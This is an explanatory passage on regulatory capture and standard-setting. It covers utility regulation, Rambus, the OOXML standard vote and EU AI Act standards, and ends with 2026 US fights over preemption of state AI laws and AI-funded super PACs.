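Suppose an industry can make a product for $10 a unit and sells 30 − p units at a price of p dollars. A monopoly would charge $20, sell ten units and earn $100. At $19 it would sell 11 units and earn $99. The first dollar off the price therefore costs the industry only $1 and saves consumers at least $10, so even a regulator who strongly favours the industry has a reason to make that cut. Later cuts cost the industry more. If a dollar for the firms wins w times as much support as a dollar for consumers, the regulator should stop cutting when

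w·(40 − 2p) = 30 − p

The left side is the support it would lose from firms by cutting the price slightly further, and the right side is the support it would gain from consumers. If w is 1.5, the price is $15 and the firms earn $75. If w is 3, the price is $18 and they earn $96. The firms never get the full $100, though they can come close.

*Power Play* (Van Orden, 2023) mentions a California case that looks like this kind of balancing. An electricity company asked the state's regulator to let it earn 12 percent on its shareholders' money, a consumer advocate proposed 8.49 percent, and the regulator chose 10.25 percent, almost exactly halfway. Such a compromise is only weak evidence that a regulator is independent, because a company that expects the regulator to split the difference can ask for more.

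In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman writes that Stigler's theory is better at explaining how agencies behave than why they exist. Industries often fight the creation of an agency and then gain influence over it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter adds that established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though they stood to benefit most from them.

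Peltzman also watched an industry keep its protection and then lose it. In 1971 he sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight, where federal rules kept prices high and benefited truckers and their union. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that almost every member had truckers and a union branch in his district, and the plan failed. In 1975 Ford, as president, made the same reform a priority. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was spending billions on a bankrupt railway. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's 1971 agenda. An industry can evidently lose its hold on a rule quickly once the rule becomes a political liability.

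### How influence reaches a regulator

#### Campaign money

Companies can influence a regulator by giving money to the politicians who appoint its members and control its budget. This effect is hard to measure because donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, but Van Orden avoided this problem by using a change in American law.

State commissions decide what return on equity an electric utility may earn, meaning its profit as a percentage of its shareholders' investment. No single figure is correct, so the commissioners must use their judgement. From 1935 a federal law barred many utilities from giving company funds to political campaigns. Congress repealed it in 2005, mainly to allow mergers, and the official reports on the repeal did not address its effect on donations. Utilities could then give directly in the 30 states whose own laws allowed corporate donations, but not in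 the 20 that still banned them.

Van Orden compared the two groups of states before and after the repeal:

Effect = change in authorised returns in the 30 states − change in the 20 states

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national fall in interest rates. It assumes that without the repeal, returns in the two groups would have moved in parallel, as they mostly did between 2000 and 2005. After the repeal, commissions in the 30 states authorised returns about 0.4 percentage points higher. For a utility with $2 billion of assets, half of them financed by shareholders, the increase is worth $4 million a year, while the utilities' donations rose by only about $46,000 a year.

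Van Orden also looked at utilities that the old law had exempted. They had always been free to donate in the 30 states, so the repeal should not have helped them. Their returns did not systematically rise, but their donations did. They may have been keeping up with competitors that could now donate, or something else may have changed in those states after 2005. The study is a working paper. By contrast, Fouirnaies and Fowler found that looser donation rules brought insurance companies no regulatory benefit.

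The effect, about 0.5 percentage points, appeared only where the legislature had a say in choosing commissioners. This is consistent with donations influencing commissions through politicians. It may also help explain why donations could matter here when studies of votes in Congress mostly find little effect. Few voters follow a commission's decision about a utility's return, so a politician who pressures the commission risks little.

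#### Career prospects

An official who hopes to work for an industry may avoid offending it, even if nobody mentions a job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested this in 2018 on US patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient with other likely employers. The patent office issued lower-quality patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them.

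Officials can sell their connections after they leave government. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, their revenue fell by 24 percent. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator had been more powerful. The lobbyists knew as much about law and procedure as before, so clients had apparently been paying for access to the senator. But the study measured what clients paid, and clients may have overestimated what access could achieve.

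The prospect of a job in the industry they regulate does not always make officials lenient. A company may prefer to hire someone who has enforced the rules strictly, because that person knows the rules well and has a reputation for competence. Agencies also need people who understand the industry, and would find it harder to recruit them if nobody could move between government and industry.

#### Control of information

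Regulators often have to ask companies what a rule would cost or whether it is technically possible. A company can withhold unfavourable data, present its best examples, or send more material than the agency can read. An honest official who relies on this information may write the rule the company wants.

A company has less power to sway a regulator with its own information when someone else can check its claims. A utility knows better than its commission what return it needs to attract investors, but several studies that Van Orden cites found lower authorised returns where a consumer advocate took part in the hearings. Rival companies can also expose one another's false claims, unless they all want the same rule.

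#### Shared outlook

Officials may come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, describes regulators who sincerely believe that they can best serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. These regulators may admire the industry's executives, have friends who work there, or see themselves as part of the same group.

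Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from persuasion, because the industry may be right. An official who has heard only the industry's case is more likely to have been captured than one who has heard good objections and rejected them. The industry's influence weakens when its companies want opposite rules, since officials cannot adopt both outlooks.

### When politicians demand payment

In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney reversed Stigler's theory, arguing that politicians can propose a harmful rule and then collect money for dropping it. Suppose a bill would cost each of ten firms $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of passing. Each firm would pay up to $2 million to stop it, so the bill's sponsor could in principle collect $20 million without passing it. Andrei Shleifer, another contributor to Lancieri and colleagues' collection, saw a similar practice in a study of the rules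 small firms must satisfy before opening. In many countries, officials appeared to keep these rules partly so they could take bribes for waiving them.

McChesney's theory has its own commitment problem. A politician who takes money to drop a bill can propose it again next year, and firms that expect this will pay less. The threat must also be believable, which is difficult if the rule would anger voters.

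The theory makes donations harder to interpret. If companies pay and no rule changes, the money may have achieved nothing, or it may have prevented a rule that nobody else knew about. Van Orden found that utilities gave more to candidates in years when commissions set new returns, which could mean the utilities were seeking favours or politicians were demanding money. But the authorised returns also rose relative to those in the other states, so the utilities seem to have gained more than protection from a threat.

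### What counts as proof

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal agency to regulate the railways. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it records only what one interested observer expected.

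In the same book, Carpenter asks anyone who alleges capture to do three things. First, they must give an account, open to challenge, of what policy would serve the public. Second, they must show that actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted. Third, they must show that the industry deliberately sought this change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

Evidence that an industry benefited from a regulation does not prove that it captured the regulator. In 1927 federal regulators refused to open more radio frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, although historians had long treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision. Carpenter argues that a drug regulator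 may approve new drugs from older companies faster even if nobody influences it, because it has seen more of their products and knows those companies better.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's standard exceptionally demanding and notes that they admit probably no case meets it without controversy. The hardest part is defining the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging an agency against the purpose of the law it enforces. This gives investigators something definite to test, but an industry may have shaped the law too. Van Orden's study meets the second requirement and partly meets the third, because donations and returns both rose. For the first, it assumes that lower returns are better for the public as long as utilities can still attract investment.

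Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a safety rule would bring $100 million in benefits and cost $60 million. If industry influence reduces its benefits by $30 million, the rule still leaves the public $10 million better off, which Moss and Carpenter call weak capture. If influence reduces the benefits by $50 million, the public would be $10 million better off without the rule. They call this strong capture and suspect that it is rare. Repealing the weakly captured rule would lose the remaining $10 million, so repairing it makes more sense.

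In Stigler's examples, companies use regulation to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often try to weaken or remove regulation, and call this corrosive capture. Debates about AI involve both possibilities.

### Influence over AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They mostly chose people in the United States and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

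The interviewees mainly feared corrosive capture, which leaves weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of rules to limit competition. One of them thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars, since few newcomers could afford it anyway.

The interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems and solutions officials discuss. It came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies framed regulation as a threat to America's race with China, or published voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for legislation. Thirteen interviews mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Only four named donations as important at that time. (In 2025 AI investors and executives pledged tens of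 millions of dollars to political groups.)

Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. After leaving government, he took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser European rules on models like Mistral's. This is an example of a former official using government experience on a company's behalf, though it doesn't show how much difference his lobbying made.

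These counts show what a small group of informed people noticed, and they may have noticed some channels more easily than others. Carpenter's first requirement would also be hard to apply to AI, because the interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts accountability first could disagree about whether the same weak rule was a case of capture.

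#### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles were a random sample from a set that researchers had collected while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search, covering periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The results for the two groups of articles were very different.

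| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles reporting a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying appeared 13 times as often in the first group of articles as in the second. This difference must come largely from which stories the researchers chose and what the reporters covered, rather than from how much the companies lobbied. A private meeting that no journalist discovers will not appear in either group.

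The results also depend on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and their initial lists of mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This probably removed some mistakes, but another team might have reached a different total.

Coding the news in this way can show which tactics journalists report and which arguments accompany them. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Researchers can use such a catalogue to decide what to investigate next, but it cannot show how common the tactics are or whether they changed a rule. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or disregarding an existing law, need not involve influencing a regulator. Birhane and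 colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and that conclusion needs stronger evidence than a count of news reports.

#### The case for listening to industry

Some industry influence improves regulation. AI companies know things about their systems that officials do not, and a rule written without that knowledge may be impossible to follow or may miss the real danger. Wei and colleagues consider industry participation both inevitable and desirable for this reason. Nolan McCarty argues that in complex industries generally, a regulator who depends on companies for information will often make decisions that favour them, but the public may still do better than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated.

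People who give policymakers useful advice often also promote their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior cybercrime-prevention officials to a hearing. They gave Congress some valuable information, mixed with points that suited their employer. Companies have also helped pay for technical experts in congressional offices. The staffer thought that technical expertise made those offices less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. The experts may have spotted rules that would not work, or they may have shared the industry's outlook.

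The same staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage. The staffer compared arguing with them about those details to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce new ones.

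## Competition over technical standards

Companies' advantage on technical details is greatest when their own engineers write the rules, as they do for most technical standards. A technical standard is a shared specification, such as the shape of a plug or the format of a document file. It may let different companies' products work together, or set a minimum level of safety or quality. Private organisations publish most standards, and firms are usually free to ignore them.

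Most firms follow technical standards because ignoring them would hurt their own business. A manufacturer that ignores the standard plug makes plugs that don't fit its customers' sockets, whereas a fishing crew that ignores its quota lands more fish. All the firms gain from agreeing on a standard, but each would prefer its own design, which it already knows how to build and may have patented.

### One agreement, two designs

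Suppose two firms each choose between design A, which the first firm developed, and design B, which the second developed. Each cell gives the first firm's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second firm chooses A | Second firm chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First firm chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both firms use A, the second firm's income would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched alone, so it complies without any police or court, and e in the earlier formula for the value of control is close to 1. Control also tends to last, because the firms can replace A only by switching together. A firm gets 3 instead of 2 when its own design wins, a difference of 1 out of a total of 5, so d is only 0.2. But if the standard survives each year with probability 0.99 and the discount factor is 0.95, that extra 1 a year is worth about 17, more than three years of the firms'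 combined income.

The firms may still fail to agree. If they choose at the same moment and neither expects the other to give way, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its own design with probability 0.6. (The second firm then expects 1.2 from either choice, 2 × 0.6 from A or 3 × 0.4 from B.) Their designs are incompatible 52 percent of the time. Each firm averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to its rival's design.

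The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that governments often face this kind of choice. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he argued that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Many scholars had instead attributed failed cooperation between states to a lack of information or of institutions to enforce agreements. A and B both lie on the frontier, so better information cannot settle the choice between them. Power can settle it by determining who takes part, who moves first and what each side gets if talks fail.

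In the example, if the first firm builds a factory for A before the second has chosen, the second does best to accept A. The first firm might also have so many customers that it would earn 2.5 from A even if no other firm adopted it. It would then never accept B, which would earn it only 2, and the second firm would have to choose between accepting A and earning 2, or earning nothing.

Krasner's cases differ in how much harm the weaker side could do by refusing to cooperate. Countries that objected to being photographed from space could not stop the satellites, so the states that owned them went ahead. But one country's radio transmitters can interfere with another's. Poorer countries also had votes in the international body that allocates radio frequencies, and they won some concessions.

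### Winning users first

A firm can set a standard before any committee meets by getting its design into enough homes. In 2006 Sony and Toshiba were backing incompatible successors to the DVD. Sony put a Blu-ray player in every PlayStation 3, so people who bought the console for games could also play its discs. This advantage was expensive, because Sony sold the early consoles at a loss. In January 2008 the film studio Warner Bros., which had been releasing films in both formats, chose Blu-ray alone. Toshiba abandoned its format, HD DVD, the next month.

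### Patents inside a standard

A firm can also profit from a standard that everyone else thinks is neutral, if the standard requires something the firm has patented. Suppose engineers are choosing between a patented circuit and an unpatented alternative that costs $1 more per chip to make. Before they choose, the patent owner can charge at most $1 per chip. Once manufacturers build their factories around the patented circuit, switching might cost them $10 per chip, and the owner can charge almost that much.

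In the 1990s the chip designer Rambus attended meetings of JEDEC, a trade organisation that was writing standards for computer memory. According to Quimbee's *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*, JEDEC adopted one standard in 1993 and a faster version in 1998 that used four inventions Rambus had patented. Rambus had not told the other members about its patents and patent applications, and it later sued manufacturers for infringement. The US Federal Trade Commission unanimously found that Rambus had broken competition law.

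In April 2008 an appeals court threw out the Federal Trade Commission's decision against Rambus, as the law firm Willkie reported in *Court of Appeals Reverses FTC Decision in Rambus Standard-Setting Case* (2008). The court reasoned that if Rambus had disclosed its patents, JEDEC might have chosen another design, or it might have kept the same design and demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. In the first case, Rambus's silence could have helped it exclude a competing technology. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Reverses Federal Trade Commission in Important Standard Setting Case* explains that the commission had not proved that JEDEC would have chosen another design. The court held that a lawful monopolist who uses deception only to charge more does not violate antitrust law. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

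The ruling left standards bodies to protect themselves mainly through their own rules. Many ask members to disclose relevant patents and promise fair licence terms before a vote, while it is still easy to choose an alternative.

### Choosing the forum and filling the seats

Microsoft's campaign for Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of its Office 2007 programs, used both routes. Some governments wanted to stop using proprietary formats for public documents, and a rival, the Open Document Format, was already an international standard. Directions on Microsoft (2007) noted that the same status for OOXML would help Microsoft answer its critics in the public sector.

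Microsoft first took the format to Ecma, a European industry standards body, which approved it and submitted it on a fast track to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. National standards bodies therefore received a finished specification of about 6,000 pages and had five months to vote on it. They could ask for corrections, but they had not taken part in the original design.

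In the usual committee process, a company needs experts who can win arguments over many drafts, but in a ballot it needs votes. *OOXML Payback Time*, an article on a standards news site, describes a last-minute rush before the OOXML ballot to join national bodies and the international committee on document formats. Many countries joined the committee as observers and then upgraded to participating members, whose votes count for more. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. The Swedish institute annulled its vote because one company had voted twice.

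Approval required two majorities, and OOXML missed both in September 2007.

| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least two thirds | 53% | 75% |
| Votes against, among all national bodies | At most a quarter | 26% | 14% |

The national bodies had sent in 3,500 comments. ISO (2008) reports that these came to just over 1,000 separate issues after duplicates were removed, and that a five-day meeting in Geneva dealt with them. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. Nine of the 18 that had voted no switched to yes, as did seven of the 18 that had abstained, according to figures from Effi, a Finnish digital rights group.

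Participating members approved Office Open XML by 24 votes to 8 in the final count, with nine abstentions (Mara 2008, *Office Open XML Officially Approved as International Standard*). ISO does not count abstentions. If it did, support would have been 59 percent and the format would have failed again.

Effi also found that countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to approve the format in 2007, but the link was not significant in 2008. The evidence of packing is therefore stronger for the 2007 vote, which Microsoft lost, than for the 2008 vote, which it won. Some countries probably changed their votes because the meeting had fixed problems they cared about. The corruption figures are weak evidence in any case, since countries with more perceived corruption are often poorer and have fewer experts to examine a 6,000-page specification.

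The rush of new members also damaged the committee. Many of them had joined for one decision, much like the man who borrowed a majority in Beanstalk, and did not return ballots on other subjects. The committee, which the other members still needed, then struggled to reach the turnout its rules required.

#### Why some countries' firms arrive early

Engineers have usually settled most of a standard before it comes to a vote. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied influence over these earlier stages by surveying companies in several countries and industries. ISO and the IEC produce about 85 percent of international product standards. Büthe and Mattli found that influence in these two bodies depends on whether a country's own standards system gives firms timely information and lets them present a common position, not on the country's economic power.

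European countries generally have one main national body, such as Germany's DIN, which passes news from ISO to local firms and carries their views back. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so an American firm may learn of a proposal late, when changes are hard to make, and find that other Americans are asking for something different. The positions are reversed in international accounting, where the United States has had a single powerful standard-setter and Europe's national systems were fragmented.

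This conflicts with a simple reading of Krasner, in which the largest economy gets its way. Krasner's strong states could often act alone, but a company that wants an ISO standard needs the support of national bodies, each of which has one vote. Economic power probably matters most when a country can make it painful for others to walk away, and organisation matters more once everyone has accepted the committee's procedure. The OOXML case falls between these two situations, since an American company overcame its country's disadvantage by working through many national bodies at once.

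### The cost of holding out

Committees that work by consensus cannot end an argument with a final vote. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* describes the result as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

The payoffs from the two-firm game give an estimate of how much time this wastes. Suppose each firm loses value at 10 percent a year while it waits. A firm that could have 2 by conceding now loses about 0.2 by waiting another year. It gains an extra 1 if its rival concedes first, so it will wait only if there is about a 20 percent chance each year of that happening. If both firms concede at that rate, the average delay is two and a half years. The delay uses up the whole gain from winning, so each firm expects only 2, the same as if it had conceded on the first day.

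| Payoff to winner and loser | Average delay | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2.5 years | 2 |
| 3.5 and 1.5 | 6.7 years | 1.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 15 years | 1 |

The total at stake is 5 in every row. The delay grows because the firms care more about whose design wins. A coin toss would give each firm 2.5 on average without any delay, but it might pick the worse design. A firm with a better design may hold out longer, so waiting can help select the better one. Farrell and Simcoe find that either method can be better, and that letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can improve on both.

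In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) tested the idea on the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the standards the internet runs on. The task force became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a mostly academic network into a commercial one. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. He also compared official standards with documents that went through much the same process but were only informational, which gave companies less reason to fight over them.

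Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard. Comparing official standards with other documents helps rule out explanations that would have slowed both, such as a growing number of participants. It does less to rule out the possibility that the technical difficulty of official standards increased faster than that of the other documents.

### When a law relies on the standard

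Control over a standard is more valuable when a law gives firms a reason to follow it. The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. It then checks the text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers.

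Companies may use a method other than the standard, but they must then show that it satisfies the law. Suppose following the standard costs a company $1 million, while designing and defending an alternative costs $3 million. Although the standard is formally voluntary, whoever writes it can add requirements costing the company almost $2 million before the alternative becomes cheaper. A firm whose existing practices become the standard avoids most of that added cost.

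Existing international standards could have given some firms this advantage. ISO and the IEC had published one for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and companies were using it. In a 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had judged that standard unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. The standard and the Act differed in their basic understanding of risk and in the purpose of a management system. The decision moved the contest to Europe's own committee, though many companies could take part there too.

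#### Who writes the European standards

The committee, JTC 21, had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at its November 2025 meeting, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. National standards bodies appoint most of the experts and cast the formal votes. Four organisations with EU funding represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They can join the drafting groups with the same rights as other experts, but on the full committee they are observers without a vote, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). The small-business organisation leads the group that drafts some of the most important standards, so an organisation can have influence without a vote. Commission officials also attend without voting.

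The share of participants who work for industry is disputed. *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 16 percent of a sample of members came from universities and 9 percent from civil society. The Commission cites a survey by the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. Some independents may be consultants with corporate clients, which could explain part of the difference. The respondents may also not have been typical of the committee.

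Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect, so the public's right to see EU law does not cover them. The right therefore applies only once it is too late to influence the text, although outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs.

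In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but still asked it to push the standards bodies to be more open.

#### Where the drafts stand

The first of the standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The full set must also cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work ran late, and a July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

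In the two-firm game, both firms get nothing until they agree, but here a company that dislikes a coming law may prefer to have no standard if missing standards lead legislators to postpone the law. This gives some participants a reason to hold out, though it does not show that any did. The drafting was difficult, and a February 2025 Commission review of all the drafts found problems with their structure and level of detail.

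Attempts to speed up standard-setting can also shift control over it. In October 2025 the standards bodies allowed some drafts to skip the final formal vote and assigned small groups to finish them, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The four societal organisations can normally comment during both the public enquiry and the formal vote, so skipping the vote removes one of their chances to comment. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce European standards from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would also let other standards organisations contribute, which would give companies more forums to choose from.

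### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, need standards to work with other software. These include protocols, which specify the messages that two programs exchange. Companies published several protocols for agents in 2024 and 2025 without waiting for a formal standards body.

| Protocol | What it lets an agent do | Origin | Early governance |
|---|---|---|---|
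| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Use tools and data | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation from December 2025 |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Exchange tasks with other agents | Google, April 2025 | Linux Foundation from June 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Prove that a user authorised a payment | Google, September 2025 | Google, with payment companies as partners |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Complete a purchase from a shop | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | OpenAI and Stripe |

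MCP gained users first. A company that connects its database through MCP can serve any AI product that supports the protocol, and each new connection makes the protocol more useful to the makers of those products. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted it in March 2025. Payment standards were less settled, with several overlapping protocols. A shop can support more than one if it pays for the extra engineering, so disagreement does less harm than in the two-firm game and competing designs can survive for longer.

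The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon among others. The largest paying members have seats on its board, which controls the budget and admits new projects. Each project keeps control of its own technical direction. When Anthropic donated MCP, it said the protocol's governance would not change, so the lead maintainers, who had created MCP at Anthropic, kept their power to veto technical decisions.

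By donating MCP, Anthropic therefore mainly gave up the ability to take back sole ownership of the project or change its licence terms alone. Its engineers still had influence over both the message format, which is an operational rule, and the procedure for changing it, which is a collective-choice rule.

A founder can profit from giving up control of its protocol. Suppose a rival would earn 2 by adopting the protocol, but nothing if the founder later changed it to favour its own products. The rival could earn 1.2 with a separate design. If it sees a 50% chance of such a change, adopting is worth only 1 on average, so it refuses. If donating the protocol reduces that chance to 10%, adopting is worth 1.8 and the rival joins. The founder then earns 3, instead of perhaps 1.2 alone, because the donation makes its commitment not to favour its own products more credible.

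When a company donates a shared technology, its rivals have good reason to check what the donation covers. Google, IBM and the transport company Lyft launched Istio, a program for managing network traffic, in 2017. IBM expected Google to hand the project to a neutral foundation. In 2020 Google instead transferred the trademark to a new organisation it had set up, and IBM objected publicly. Istio moved to a Linux Foundation body only in 2022. Its code was open throughout, so anyone could have started a competing version, but a company that abandons a shared standard on its own loses most of the benefit of using one.

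## Who sets the rules for AI companies and their models

Four kinds of institution make most of the rules for American AI companies and their models. Legislatures decide what every company must do. Government departments set terms for the AI they buy. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and the developers' boards of directors choose who runs them. By 2026, rivals were competing for influence over all four.

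### States or Washington

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) notes that states have led on AI regulation while Congress debated. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires major developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. Congress can preempt, or override, such laws. Preemption is a collective-choice rule because it determines who may regulate AI and can leave open what the regulations will be.

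Companies that want light regulation have a good reason to want federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A company that sells nationwide often finds it easiest to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so it has to defeat strict rules in every large state to avoid them. Preemption replaces these contests with a single one in Congress, but the company then risks a strict federal law, which would also apply everywhere.

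President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge these laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny the states that had passed them some of the remaining money from a broadband programme. It also asked other agencies whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The law would not be repealed, but compliance, e in the value formula, would probably fall close to zero.

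An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order argues that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders, and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false answers. A White House framework from March 2026 added that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects national security, according to Biometric Update.

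Opponents reply that preemption without a federal law would leave almost no rules. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the industry in June 2026 as essentially unregulated at the federal level. The state laws may also be less burdensome than the order suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. That weakens the case for overriding the state laws, but it also means the public would lose less if Congress did.

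#### What Congress would offer in exchange

Later proposals paired preemption with federal duties for developers.

| Proposal | Federal duties or powers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | A "minimally burdensome" standard, still to be written | Lawsuits and funding conditions |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Requirements for the most advanced models | Blocks laws on AI development for three years, but not laws on its use |
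| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed two California laws the draft would affect. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would limit such reporting to the leading companies. The other requires large AI services to mark images, audio and video as AI-generated, and the draft would replace part of it with voluntary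 standards. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan both backed the FRONTIER Act the next month. The act's requirements would grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Senate draft, which Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes based on a Reuters report, went further than either. Different people wrote these proposals, but in nine months the federal regulation offered in exchange for preemption appears to have grown from a light national standard to a power to stop a model's release.

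The three-year limit in the June draft would greatly reduce the value of preemption. At the discount factor of 0.95 used for the bay, the first three years of a permanent yearly benefit account for about 14 percent of its total value. A three-year ban would be worth more if companies expected Congress to renew it, or if the systems they built during it were hard to regulate afterwards.

If Congress permanently preempts state AI laws in return for federal safeguards, a later Congress could repeal the safeguards but keep the preemption. Supporters of state regulation therefore have reason to demand federal rules that are difficult to undo, or preemption that expires.

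### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors funded both sides of this argument, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists the network's main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

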